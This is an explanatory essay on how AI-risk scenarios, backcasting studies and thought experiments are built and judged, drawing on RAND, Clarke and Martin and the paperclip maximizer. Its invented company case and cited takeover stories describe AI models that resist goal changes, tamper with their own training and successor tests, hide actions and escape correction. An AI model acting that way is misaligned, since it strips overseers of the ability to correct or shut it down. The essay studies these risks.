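# Designing hypothetical scenarios and thought experiments that illustrate AI risk

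## What these scenarios are and what they are for

An AI risk scenario is an invented account of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Scenarios range in length from a page to a novel. Well-known examples include the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and AI 2027, a story of the near future with dated events, published in 2025.

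People invent such cases because the events in question have not happened. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of humanity losing control of its machines to count. Anyone who wants to discuss that danger concretely has to invent a scenario and then judge how much it is worth. Governments now read this material too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, used scenarios and forecasts from two outside organisations to show policymakers the range of outcomes.

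In one hypothetical scenario, an AI company hands most of its research to its own models. The models have aims the company did not intend, and by the time the staff notice, they can no longer correct those aims.

### Misalignment and loss of control

The trouble in that story begins with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without anyone writing a bad aim into the system, because developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs score well, and more than one aim can produce a good score. Sometimes the score poorly measures what people want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In other cases the model learns the wrong aim from its training. Researchers trained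 an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The story ends in loss of control, which sources define differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for never explaining what control is.

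This matters even for a two-sentence story. Suppose the company cannot retrain its models but can still cut the power to them cheaply. Losing the ability to modify them counts as a loss of control under the European wording, but not under that of Bengio and colleagues. Two readers could therefore agree on every event and still disagree about whether the story contains a loss of control.

Misalignment need not lead to loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a developer may keep a misaligned system in check with enough safety measures. People can also lose control without any resistance from the machines, when they delegate so many decisions that they can no longer follow them. The invented case could end with or without loss of control, and its author would have to choose.

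### The same case in five forms

A scenario describes a possible course of events, with causes linking one event to the next. Written as a scenario, the case might go like this. In March the company lets its models design most experiments, because a rival already does. By summer the models also write the tests that decide which new model replaces them. In October an engineer discovers that the models have been favouring successors that share their unintended aims, and that the retraining software has become too complicated for any human on the staff to understand.

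A thought experiment leaves out most of that detail and keeps what it needs to test one claim. Suppose the company can check one in every hundred of a model's results, and the model can detect which one. If the checked results are all correct, can the company infer anything about the other ninety-nine? This version omits the rival and the engineer because the answer does not depend on them.

Thought experiments can also be quantitative. *The Polarity Problem* imagines that each new artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks) has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, then compares a world with one such system to a world with many. With one system, the chance that none is aligned is 90 percent. With a hundred independent systems, it falls to 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 3 in 100,000, although on average about ninety of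 the hundred would be misaligned. This drop depends on the systems being independent. A hundred copies of one model would probably be all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance that none is aligned would stay near 90 percent.

A forecast version of the case would give a probability for an event that someone can later check. For example, it might give a 3 percent chance (an invented figure) that by the end of 2030 a leading AI company will announce that it tried and failed to retrain a model it was using for research. Climate scientists distinguish strictly between forecasts and scenarios. In the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, forecasts indicate the outcomes considered most likely, while scenarios are alternative pictures of the future with no likelihoods attached. Writers on AI are less strict, and many use "scenario" for a story that is also their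 best guess.

A threat model is a general account of a danger, one that many different stories could share. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits it into a development model of how powerful AI comes about and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. In the invented case, the threat model is that companies reward models for research that reviewers approve of, which trains the models to aim for approval instead of truth. Once such models build and grade their successors, the reviewers can no longer notice that this has happened.

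Only a staged test involves a real AI model, so it is the only form of scenario that produces observations of how a model behaves. For example, researchers give a model free access to a simulated company's servers, leave a memo in the files about plans to retrain it the next day, and record whether it alters the training script. However, these are observations of behaviour in a fictional setting. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies relevant to loss of control and rated none of them high on external validity, meaning how well a finding carries over to real use.

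### What an invented case can do

The most modest use of a scenario is to show that an outcome is possible. One coherent story that is consistent with the known facts is enough, just as one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, described a study of this sort in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong using nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nuclear war fell short: even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads, some people would probably survive. The team could not rule out the other two. They also concluded that the AI would need four things:

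- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on once there were no humans to support it

This analysis doesn't estimate a probability. The team asked whether an AI could succeed and deliberately left aside whether any AI would try. Showing that an outcome is possible doesn't show that it is likely. A bridge player can be dealt thirteen spades, for example, but the odds are about 1 in 635 billion. Whether an outcome is possible also depends on the scenario's starting conditions. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply posted on the LessWrong forum, one participant argues that killing everyone becomes far easier once an AI already controls the population, and that the AI would then be in no hurry.

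People use "plausible" to mean both "possible" and "probable", but Uuk and colleagues define it. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but that evidence has serious weaknesses. They state that the label is not a probability estimate and does not mean the risk is unlikely.

Explaining a mechanism is harder, because each step must follow from the one before for a stated reason, and readers should be able to identify where an intervention would break the sequence. Shah shows why the explanation needs both a development model, which describes how the AI is built, and a risk model, which describes how it causes harm. One old picture of dangerous AI is the utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action scoring highest on a fixed goal and so seeks power and resources. This is a risk model without a development model, and Shah cannot say how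 likely such a system is. If he starts instead from how developers train neural networks, he has a development model without a risk model and cannot name the solutions that would help. Even a complete mechanism may be a minor one, or never operate at all. DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the published threat models in 2022 and thought that many of them made similar arguments and that researchers agreed more than their disputes suggested, which is mildly reassuring.

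Some authors do want to predict the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He judged the result against other stories, and knew of none that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. A prediction succeeds if its checkable claims come true more often than those of its rivals. It cannot rule out futures its author didn't describe, and because each added detail could be wrong, even an excellent prediction of this kind will almost certainly contain errors.

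A story can also be used to test a policy. For example, a writer could add a rule to the invented case that the company must keep a team of humans who can retrain the models without the models' help. October might still go the same way if the team has done no research of its own for a year and cannot read the code. The writer would then have found a requirement that the rule left out, which is regular practice. This would not show that the amended rule would work, because the author controls the events and can make any policy succeed. The exercise is therefore most useful when a hostile reader proposes the next event.

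In a risk estimate, scenarios are the events to which people assign probabilities. The probability of the danger is the sum of the probabilities of every route to it, and the usual mistake is to count only one story. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) cites a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among the possible causes. A sudden superintelligence received 16 percent on average. Two stories by the researcher Paul Christiano, which share the title *What failure looks like*, received 18 and 16 percent. War and misuse received 26 percent, and "other" received 25. An estimate built on the single most popular story would have missed more than four fifths of the risk as these respondents saw it. A set of scenarios works well for an estimate when the scenarios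 do not overlap and leave little probability for "other".

The remaining job is persuasion. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a short reference entry, notes that people often use such narratives to make abstract risks more tangible. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans and presents them as avoidable. Critch and Tsimerman say they hope that publishing these scenarios will build the public support that large institutions need before they act. A persuasive scenario succeeds if readers change their minds or their conduct. A vivid falsehood can do the same, so success is no evidence that the story is sound. An author who wants to persuade honestly must also meet the standard of one of the other jobs.

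### The AI Vignettes Project

AI Impacts is one of the few research groups that wrote down what they wanted from such stories before collecting them. Its *AI Vignettes Project* page (2021) describes an effort to write "concrete plausible future histories" of AI and lists five purposes, none of which is prediction or persuasion. The group wanted to check that abstract views about the future, including proposed safe outcomes as well as extinction, have a believable concrete version. It hoped to develop better intuitions by thinking cases through, and to notice themes that recur across stories. It also wanted to reduce bias in how people imagine the future by filling out the range of feasible futures, and to keep a collection of the stories for others to use.

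The method has four steps:

1. Write a draft.
2. Ask for comments on its realism.
3. Revise the draft in response.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the objections die down.

The workshop announcement that Kokotajlo posted for the project gives examples of the objections the organisers had in mind. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another was that an author who had twenty nations promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI should explain why and how they would do so. A critic of the invented case might ask why the company did not keep a trusted older model to check the new ones. The author must then supply a reason or change the plot, and either response makes a hidden assumption explicit.

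The stopping rule is the weak point, because objections can die down when the critics share the author's assumptions or are tired, not only when the story has become realistic. The procedure also tests stories one at a time, so a collection can be heavily biased even if each story in it is believable. AI Impacts admitted that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios to write, although the aim was to reduce bias.

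### Similar stories, different assumptions

By 2021 there were so many stories of AI takeover that researchers had trouble telling them apart. Clarke and Martin sorted seven of them by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually, whether one system takes over or many do, and what aims the systems pursue and how they acquired them. In a follow-up, they asked what would have to be true for each story to happen: which human decisions must go wrong, how strong the pressure is to keep deploying AI, how capable the systems must be, and how far short-term fixes can correct their behaviour.

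Three of the seven scenarios have different answers to Clarke and Martin's questions, though they sound nearly identical in summary. In each, AI systems spread gradually through the economy, developers have trained them toward the wrong target, and humans lose control.

| Story | What training rewards | How people respond to trouble | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (Christiano) | Good figures, such as fewer reported crimes | Occasional fixes; few visible disasters | Humans gradually lose influence but may survive |
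| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano) | A world that looks good to human judges | Many fixes after many small disasters; the fixes eventually fail | The systems seize their own sensors; humans die or lose all power |
| *Production Web* (Critch) | Maximum output | Little effort to fix anything, because the profits are too large | The systems use up resources that humans need to live |

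A law requiring companies to repair every fault they find would change a great deal in *Production Web*, where hardly anyone is trying to repair faults. In the middle story, people already repair faults as fast as they appear, and the repairs hide the problem until it is too late. Someone who had read only one of the three stories would form a confident and possibly wrong opinion of the law.

The scenarios differ most in speed. In a fast story, a single AI system becomes vastly more capable in a short time. The writer needs few assumptions about human folly but a very strong one about technology, that the system can seize power from a weak starting position. In a slow story, people hand power to the systems, so the writer can assume less about the technology but has to explain why companies and governments keep deploying the systems for years despite mounting warnings.

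The invented case includes none of this. If the company's models become a hundred times more capable in a week, the author has to explain the leap in capability but not the staff's failure to react. If the handover takes three years, the author has to explain why no one stopped it at any of the quarterly meetings where they could have. Clarke and Martin's rule of thumb is that the more separate decisions must all go wrong, the less plausible the story is.

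## Whether a scenario must begin from a fixed end state

A writer can choose a scenario's end state, the situation in which it finishes, before or after working out the events. In a scenario about an AI company, for example, the writer might decide at the outset that the company will lose control of its models, then work out how. Alternatively, the writer can start from the company's initial situation and work out what happens next, in which case the end state may turn out to be harmless. Writers may choose between these methods without noticing.

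### Sorting scenarios by the question they answer

Professional futurists faced this choice long before it came up for AI, mostly in work on energy, transport and the environment. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. A predictive scenario answers "what will happen?", an exploratory scenario answers "what can happen?", and a normative scenario answers "how could we reach a chosen target?" Each category has two types. *The Field of Scenarios*, a working paper by Goeminne and Mutombo, gives the question behind each of the six types, and the last column below applies these questions to the invented company.

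| Category | Type | Question | For the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likeliest development unfolds? | How much of the research will models do by next December? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | What will happen if the rival hands over its research first? |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | How might rivals and regulators behave, whatever the company does? |
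| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | What might follow if the company keeps a human retraining team? |
| Normative | Preserving | How could we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | Could stricter review rules keep the models correctable? |
| Normative | Transforming | How could we reach the target when the present structure blocks the change? | Could the company keep control if competition makes any slowdown ruinous? |

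A scenario's type depends partly on who is asking. The rival's behaviour is an external factor for the company, but a government that can regulate both firms would treat the same story as a strategic scenario. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids, and they concede that what-if scenarios are hard to distinguish from exploratory ones.

Only normative scenarios start from a fixed end state, while in the other categories the end state is something to work out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) combines the two approaches. It takes the broad aim of avoiding catastrophe as settled, but for each scenario it still has to establish the preconditions, the main difficulties and what a successful end state would look like.

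The typology has no obvious place for a study that starts from human extinction as a fixed ending and examines how it could come about. Such a study is exploratory because its question is "what can happen?", but the typology associates fixing the ending first with targets people want to reach, and extinction is not such a target.

### Direction and values are separate choices

An older classification handles this better. *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) lists 14 characteristics on which about 70 scenario studies differ. One is whether a scenario includes norms, and another is its vantage point. A scenario can start from the present and run forward, or it can fix a specific future situation first and work backward to the steps that would lead to it, which is called backcasting.

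Van Notten and colleagues call backcasting "invariably normative". That would rule out non-normative backcasting, one of the four combinations that should be possible if the two characteristics are independent.

Work on AI has examples of all four. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the present and develops five futures, including paths on which AI capabilities level off, without recommending any of them. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, also runs forward, and the group says it was not trying to reach any particular ending. The same group's *AI 2040* also works forward step by step, but as a recommendation. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where participants took desirable futures as given and asked how the world had got there. Vermeer's RAND study belongs to the supposedly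 empty combination. He recounts in Scientific American that his team fixed extinction as the ending, without wanting it, and worked out what it would take.

| | Starts from the present | Starts from a fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Özcan and colleagues' five futures; *AI 2027* | Vermeer's extinction study |
| Normative | AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 | Lempert and colleagues' workshop |

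(van Notten and colleagues define "normative" more widely than the table does. They include probable futures along with preferable ones, which would move *AI 2027* down a row.)

A scenario can take a catastrophe as its fixed end state without treating it as a goal, much as an air-crash investigator starts from the wreck. In Vermeer's study, only the imagined AI might have extinction as a goal.

The difference affects how much a low probability matters. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, observe that normative scenarios seldom come with probabilities, because their makers assume that people can change the odds by working toward the goal. That assumption is reasonable when the ending is hopeful, so an unlikely route to a good future may still be worth publishing as a plan. But a low probability does count against a disaster scenario, unless a person or machine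 in the story is working toward the disaster and will try again when a step fails.

Choosing an ending still involves a value judgment. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) deliberately leaves "major global catastrophe" undefined because its meaning is a difficult moral question. It specifies only that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic. By that standard, the invented company's inability to correct its models is not yet a catastrophe, and the writer must still show some harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, which avoids relying on one definition but requires the writer to produce several stories.

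A scenario's ending should be specific enough that a reader can tell whether the story has reached it. IPBES's *Target-seeking (normative) scenarios*, guidance from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, calls for a clear objective at the outset, such as the extent of natural habitat remaining. For an AI scenario, "Humanity has lost control" is too vague, but "Nobody on the staff can change the models' aims within thirty days" is specific enough.

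### What a fixed ending is good for

The simplest argument for fixing the ending in advance is that it keeps the story about the risk. If a company's board asks for a scenario of losing control and receives a story in which an engineer notices the problem and corrects it, the story may be realistic, but the board still doesn't have the scenario it asked for.

A fixed ending also reduces the work. A story with twelve monthly turning points and three possible outcomes at each has 3 to the twelfth power, or 531,441, possible versions. One reason Lempert and colleagues give for backcasting is that possibilities multiply as one looks further ahead, and starting from a specific future limits how many anyone has to consider. They add that participants tend to stay anchored in the present, and that a distant starting point helps counteract this.

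The best-supported argument for a fixed end state is that a strict ending exposes missing steps. Vermeer's team required human extinction, rather than a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. A pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. So the path needed a combination of pathogens with a joint lethality close to 100 percent. Even then, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after society had begun to fall apart. The AI therefore had to be able to keep operating without human support.

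The climate route became more complicated in the same way. Ordinary warming was not enough, because people could move toward the poles, so the team had to add a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, and then a way to evade the international monitors who would notice their production. If the team had accepted "a catastrophe" as the ending, they could have stopped at the first pathogen and missed most of these details.

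A scenario can name an ending without working back from it, however. Van Notten and colleagues distinguish chain scenarios, which are like films, from snapshots, which are like photographs and leave the reader to guess the route. Much writing about AI takeover is closer to a snapshot. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one sudden loss of control in three steps: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humans go extinct. Working backward from extinction would mean explaining, for example, how the AI obtained laboratory equipment. The same paper attributes the lack of concrete scenarios to the focus, in discussions of sudden takeover, on preventing or aligning superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, similarly says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many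 people mention "some sort of AI takeover" without playing events all the way through.

### Why reaching the ending proves little

A determined author who starts from a fixed ending can make almost any ending convincing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that only one in a thousand conceivable paths to an ending would convince a careful reader. An author who tries 5,000 independent paths and discards the failures has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that convinces. The same author could probably do as well with the opposite ending, so a reader who sees only the finished story learns little about where the world is heading.

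Kokotajlo makes a version of this objection in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview about scenario writing. He argues that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, and is "dangerous to learn from" because its writers are not even trying to represent reality correctly. He is defending his own method, and a study written backward from its ending need not be fiction in his sense. But an author who has settled on the ending, like one with a point to prove, is tempted to include each event because the next one needs it, whether or not the previous one made it likely.

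This objection damages claims about likelihood much more than claims about possibility, for which one coherent story is enough, however the author found it.

When an author fixes the ending, failing to reach it can also be more informative than succeeding. Vermeer's team could not reach extinction through nuclear war, even with all the freedom they wanted. That finding is not conclusive, since a much more capable system might find a path that three people missed. Still, the author should publish the routes that failed, so readers can see how much searching it took to find one that worked.

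### What open-ended writing finds, and what it misses

Writing forward removes the temptation to steer events toward a chosen ending, and it turns up developments that an author working back from an AI takeover would have had no reason to invent. Kokotajlo recalls an unpublished scenario from his time at OpenAI in which one company pulled ahead in the race to automate AI research. As he worked through events step by step, he realised that the companies a few months behind would suddenly have an interest in demanding regulation and transparency. In later war games, someone proposed using very capable AI to build reliable lie detectors for humans. The detectors made treaties between governments easier to verify, but they also led to a coup and a countercoup once a president began testing people for loyalty.

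The weakness of the method is that the story may never reach the risk, even when the risk is large. Suppose the invented company has a 10 percent chance each quarter of permanently losing control of its models. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will have nothing irreversible happen in any quarter, and after three years the story will end safely. But the chance of getting through all twelve quarters is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28 percent. The company loses control in the other 72 percent of cases, so the story leaves out the more probable outcome even though the writer made the best guess at every step.

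The safe story, at 28 percent, is more probable than any other single story. Losing control has a probability of 10 percent in the first quarter, 9 percent in the second, and less in each later quarter. Together, the twelve stories in which control is lost have a probability of 72 percent, but someone who writes one story at a time can miss that danger.

Writers who work forward from the present can also extrapolate too smoothly. Van Notten and colleagues repeat the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's warning about the "unbroken line", a future in which conditions change and nobody responds. An open ending is also sometimes less open than it looks, because a writer who dislikes a first draft and starts again already knows where that draft led.

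### The RAND workshop of June 2024

Backcasting exercises on AI with real participants are rare, but one is well documented. On June 12, 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, an organisation that applies history to current decisions, brought 12 people to RAND's Washington office for seven hours. They included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to the organisers. Lempert and colleagues state that the exercise deliberately left out doomsday scenarios and existential risk.

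The organisers supplied two hopeful futures set in 2045. In *Rising Choir*, an AI tool combines the opinions of billions of people, allowing direct democracy on everything from village decisions to international treaties. There are two humanoid robots per person, which do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. In *The Singularis*, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works ten hours a week.

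The day went as follows:

1. The participants split into two groups, one for each future. They imagined themselves as the authors of a 2045 bestseller explaining how, to general surprise, AI had made the world flourish.
2. Each group had an hour to say what the key actions of 2025 to 2030 had been, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or hindered.
3. A professional journalist interviewed a spokesperson from each group as though the book had just come out.
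4. Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries, on machines that displaced workers, on the booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and on monopolies.
5. The groups reworked their paths with that history in mind, reported back, and discussed what policymakers should do soon.

The questions in the second step run forward from 2025. The exercise was still backcasting because nobody could change how the story ended.

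In the morning the *Singularis* group did produce a path. Patients with chronic diseases ask for AI implants as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go from repairing bodies to giving people new abilities. The *Rising Choir* group spent much of its time disputing its assigned future. It doubted the twentyfold growth, for instance, and pointed out that with populations shrinking in China, South Korea and Western Europe, the scenario had to assume either that robots would make up for the missing workers or that economic weight would shift to younger regions. A fixed ending helped this group in the same way it helped Vermeer's team, even though this group didn't believe its ending.

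In the afternoon both groups talked more broadly about rebuilding 20th-century institutions, the shortage of technical expertise in government, and more flexible regulation. The day's policy themes, chiefly new approaches to antitrust and more international cooperation, are sensible but general, and someone could have reached them without imagining 2045.

Lempert and colleagues think the history helped to broaden the discussion, but they report that they made no formal evaluation. Both groups heard the history before their second attempt, which might have been broader than the first anyway. For next time they recommend, among other things, letting participants write the futures themselves, even if that takes a second day. An earlier RAND exercise on eliminating traffic deaths was easier to start because everyone who came already wanted that outcome, whereas on AI the organisers found no agreement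 about what a flourishing world would be.

A later workshop avoided the disagreement by not requiring participants to want the futures they planned from. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future*, the organisation and the Windfall Trust gave 46 leaders from AI companies, labour, civil society and international organisations two very different futures and asked them to work backward to actions worth taking in 2026 whichever one came about. Participants disagreed about how likely each future was, but support emerged for measures that included using taxation and public procurement to share AI's wealth.

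### The invented case, forward and backward

When the invented case is written forward, it opens as before, with the models designing experiments from March. The staff check the results carefully until May, when there are too many to check, and managers cut the checks to one in a hundred. In June the models take over the tests for their successors. One engineer dislikes this and keeps running the old human-written tests on a spare machine. In July the newest model does unexpectedly badly on those tests. The managers would normally refuse a delay, but the rival has just postponed its own release, so they allow two weeks to investigate. The staff catch the biased selection months earlier than in the first telling, go back to the March model and lose four months of work.

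The backward version begins in October, when nobody at the company can change the models' aims by any means the company would survive. Working back from there:

- Three remedies must have failed: retraining the models, going back to an older one, and switching them off.
- Retraining fails because nobody understands the software. So the models must have rewritten it, and staff must have approved changes they could not follow, probably since June.
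- Going back to the March model fails only if the company has lost it or if it already has the unintended aims. Companies don't usually throw away a valuable model, so the aims were probably there in March.
- Switching off fails only if the company cannot live without the models. So during the summer somebody signed contracts that depend on them.

If the March model already had the wrong aims, the handover removed the people who could have corrected the misalignment but did not cause it. Even a careful review of every model built after March would miss the cause, so the company would do better to examine the March model itself or keep an older one that predates the problem. The version in which an engineer makes an unpleasant discovery in October leaves this out because it doesn't explain why the company can't go back to an earlier model.

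Writing forward produced two details that the backward version lacks, the stubborn engineer and the lucky timing of the rival's delay. The backward version leaves them out because its ending doesn't require them. But once the author knows about the old tests, the author has to explain in the backward version why nobody ran them in July. Perhaps a manager reassigned the spare machine to save money. That is believable, but it adds another decision that has to go wrong, and by Clarke and Martin's rule of thumb each such decision makes the story less plausible. The forward version also has a problem, because if the March model already had the unintended aims, the happy ending only postpones the bad outcome.

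An author with time for both approaches should first work backward to find out what the ending requires, then give the opening to a colleague who wants the company to escape.

### Which purposes need a fixed ending

Showing that an outcome is possible requires a fixed, exact ending. Vermeer's team would have reached different results, and more easily, if it had been looking for the collapse of civilisation. Explaining a mechanism also requires a fixed ending, because the author has to know which harm the mechanism is supposed to produce. The author can work backward from that harm, but each step must also follow from the one before it when someone reads the story in order.

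Fixing the ending of a prediction defeats its purpose, which is to find out how things end. The remedy for the twelve-quarter problem is to write several scenarios, or to estimate the chance of the bad outcome separately, rather than skew the single best guess toward disaster.

A risk estimate needs to fix one end state and leave open the many paths to it, because adding up the probabilities of different paths makes sense only if they all lead to the same event. If one path has a 3 percent chance of ending in extinction and another has a 5 percent chance of ending with a company that cannot retrain its models, the sum of 8 percent is not the probability of either outcome. This is why engineers start a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, from one defined failure.

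When a scenario is meant to test a policy, the best ending to fix in advance is one in which the company obeyed the rule and still lost control, because the author then has to find the gap in the rule. An open ending can work just as well if a hostile reader supplies some of the events.

A scenario meant to persuade doesn't need a fixed ending, though its author nearly always has one in mind. If the author tells readers this, they can disregard the fact that the story reached that ending and examine the steps that led to it.

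## Designing a thought experiment that tests one claim

Unlike a story about losing control of AI, a thought experiment usually improves when its author removes details. Newton imagined a spinning bucket of water to argue about the nature of space. The spinning matters to his argument, but Norton (2004) remarks in *On Thought Experiments* that it makes no difference whether the bucket is wooden or leather.

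Because a thought experiment leaves so much out, the reader learns nothing about how the situation would come about. The experiment can test a claim such as "a clean inspection record proves little", but it is useless as a forecast.

### Whether a thought experiment is an argument

Philosophers disagree about how an imagined case can teach anyone about the real world. Norton thinks a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, so whatever it teaches comes from premises that the author put in, openly or not. So far, he has been able to rewrite every scientific thought experiment he has tried as an argument. He also points out that thought experiments sometimes give wrong results, so readers need to be able to recognise a sound one from the text alone, and he thinks they can do this only by its logical form.

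The usual counterexample is Galileo's. Aristotle's followers believed that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one. If they were right, the light ball would hold the heavy one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy ball, so it would have to fall faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, this contradiction refutes Aristotle's theory and makes it obvious that everything falls at the same speed.

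*Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?* introduces James Robert Brown's position that a few thought experiments give knowledge of nature that does not rest on observation. Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, makes the more modest claim that reasoning about a particular imagined case can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information would not.

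Norton replies with a case that has the same structure as Galileo's but leads to a false conclusion. According to special relativity, a moving object shrinks in its direction of travel. In Norton's case, a rod is cut from a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves, and then drifts at an angle toward the slot. From the plate's point of view the rod has shrunk and slips through, but from the rod's point of view the slot has shrunk and the rod cannot pass. Since the rod either passes or doesn't, it is natural to conclude that the shrinking isn't real.

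That conclusion is false, and writing out the premises shows why. One premise is that the two views are identical except that the rod and slot have changed places. In fact, if the rod and slot are parallel in one view, they are tilted relative to each other in the other, and the tilt lets the long rod through the short slot. In the picture, the faulty premise was hard to notice and a harmless one stood out. Norton asks how anyone would know when imagination was going wrong like this if it had some special power beyond argument.

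The dispute is still open, but a writer on AI risk can mostly side with Norton. Even if Galileo did discover a law of nature through a thought experiment, the aims that a company's training process will produce in a model are a different kind of fact, and nobody will discover them by imagining.

### Intuition pumps and their settings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called thought experiments "intuition pumps". In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he says they are stories rather than arguments, because they produce a feeling of having understood instead of a conclusion. He coined the term to criticize John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, so a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett objected that the case works only because readers imagine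 far too simple a system.

*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, a forum post that collects Dennett's remarks, describes a test he took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter: "turn all the knobs". A critic changes one setting of the story at a time and checks whether the intuition changes. Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five settings in the Chinese Room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how big it is, what sort of being sits inside, and how fast that being works. They objected that different settings suggest different morals. Searle later protested that Hofstadter had written "a few slips" of paper where the original had "bits of paper". This delighted Dennett, because a thought experiment that fails when someone changes one word has a problem.

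An intuition pump that fails can still be useful, because it draws attention to a faulty assumption. Dennett was more critical of thought experiments that break the laws of nature, such as one in which a cow gives birth to a perfect copy of a shark. His rule of thumb was that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality.

A designer can use Norton's method to identify a thought experiment's premises and Dennett's to determine which of them the reader's reaction depends on. Analyzing the best-known thought experiment about AI requires both methods.

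### The paperclip maximizer as numbered premises

Bostrom (2003) discusses the paperclip example only briefly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper lists ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One is that it need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to serve humanity, or it might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", in which case the machine would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom returns to the example several pages later, where a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

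These passages support claims of very different size. To show that a powerful mind could have an alien motive, Bostrom needs only a coherent description of one. To show that such a mind would be fatal, he needs a good deal more:

| | Premise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A superintelligence exists. | Stipulated |
| 2 | Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. | Stipulated, though the combination with premise 1 must be possible |
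| 3 | It protects this goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. | Follows from 2, if it plans ahead and has one clear top goal |
| 4 | More matter and energy always mean more paperclips. | Needs evidence, which basic physics supplies |
| 5 | People need some of that matter and energy, and may try to switch the machine off. | Needs evidence, and nobody disputes it |
| 6 | The machine can overcome all resistance. | Needs evidence |
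| 7 | So the machine destroys humanity. | Follows from 1 to 6 |
| 8 | Real developers might build something relevantly similar. | Needs evidence from outside the story |

The first seven lines concern an imaginary machine, so a reader can accept them all and still have no reason to worry. Line 8 connects that machine to the real world, and the paperclip thought experiment cannot support that connection.

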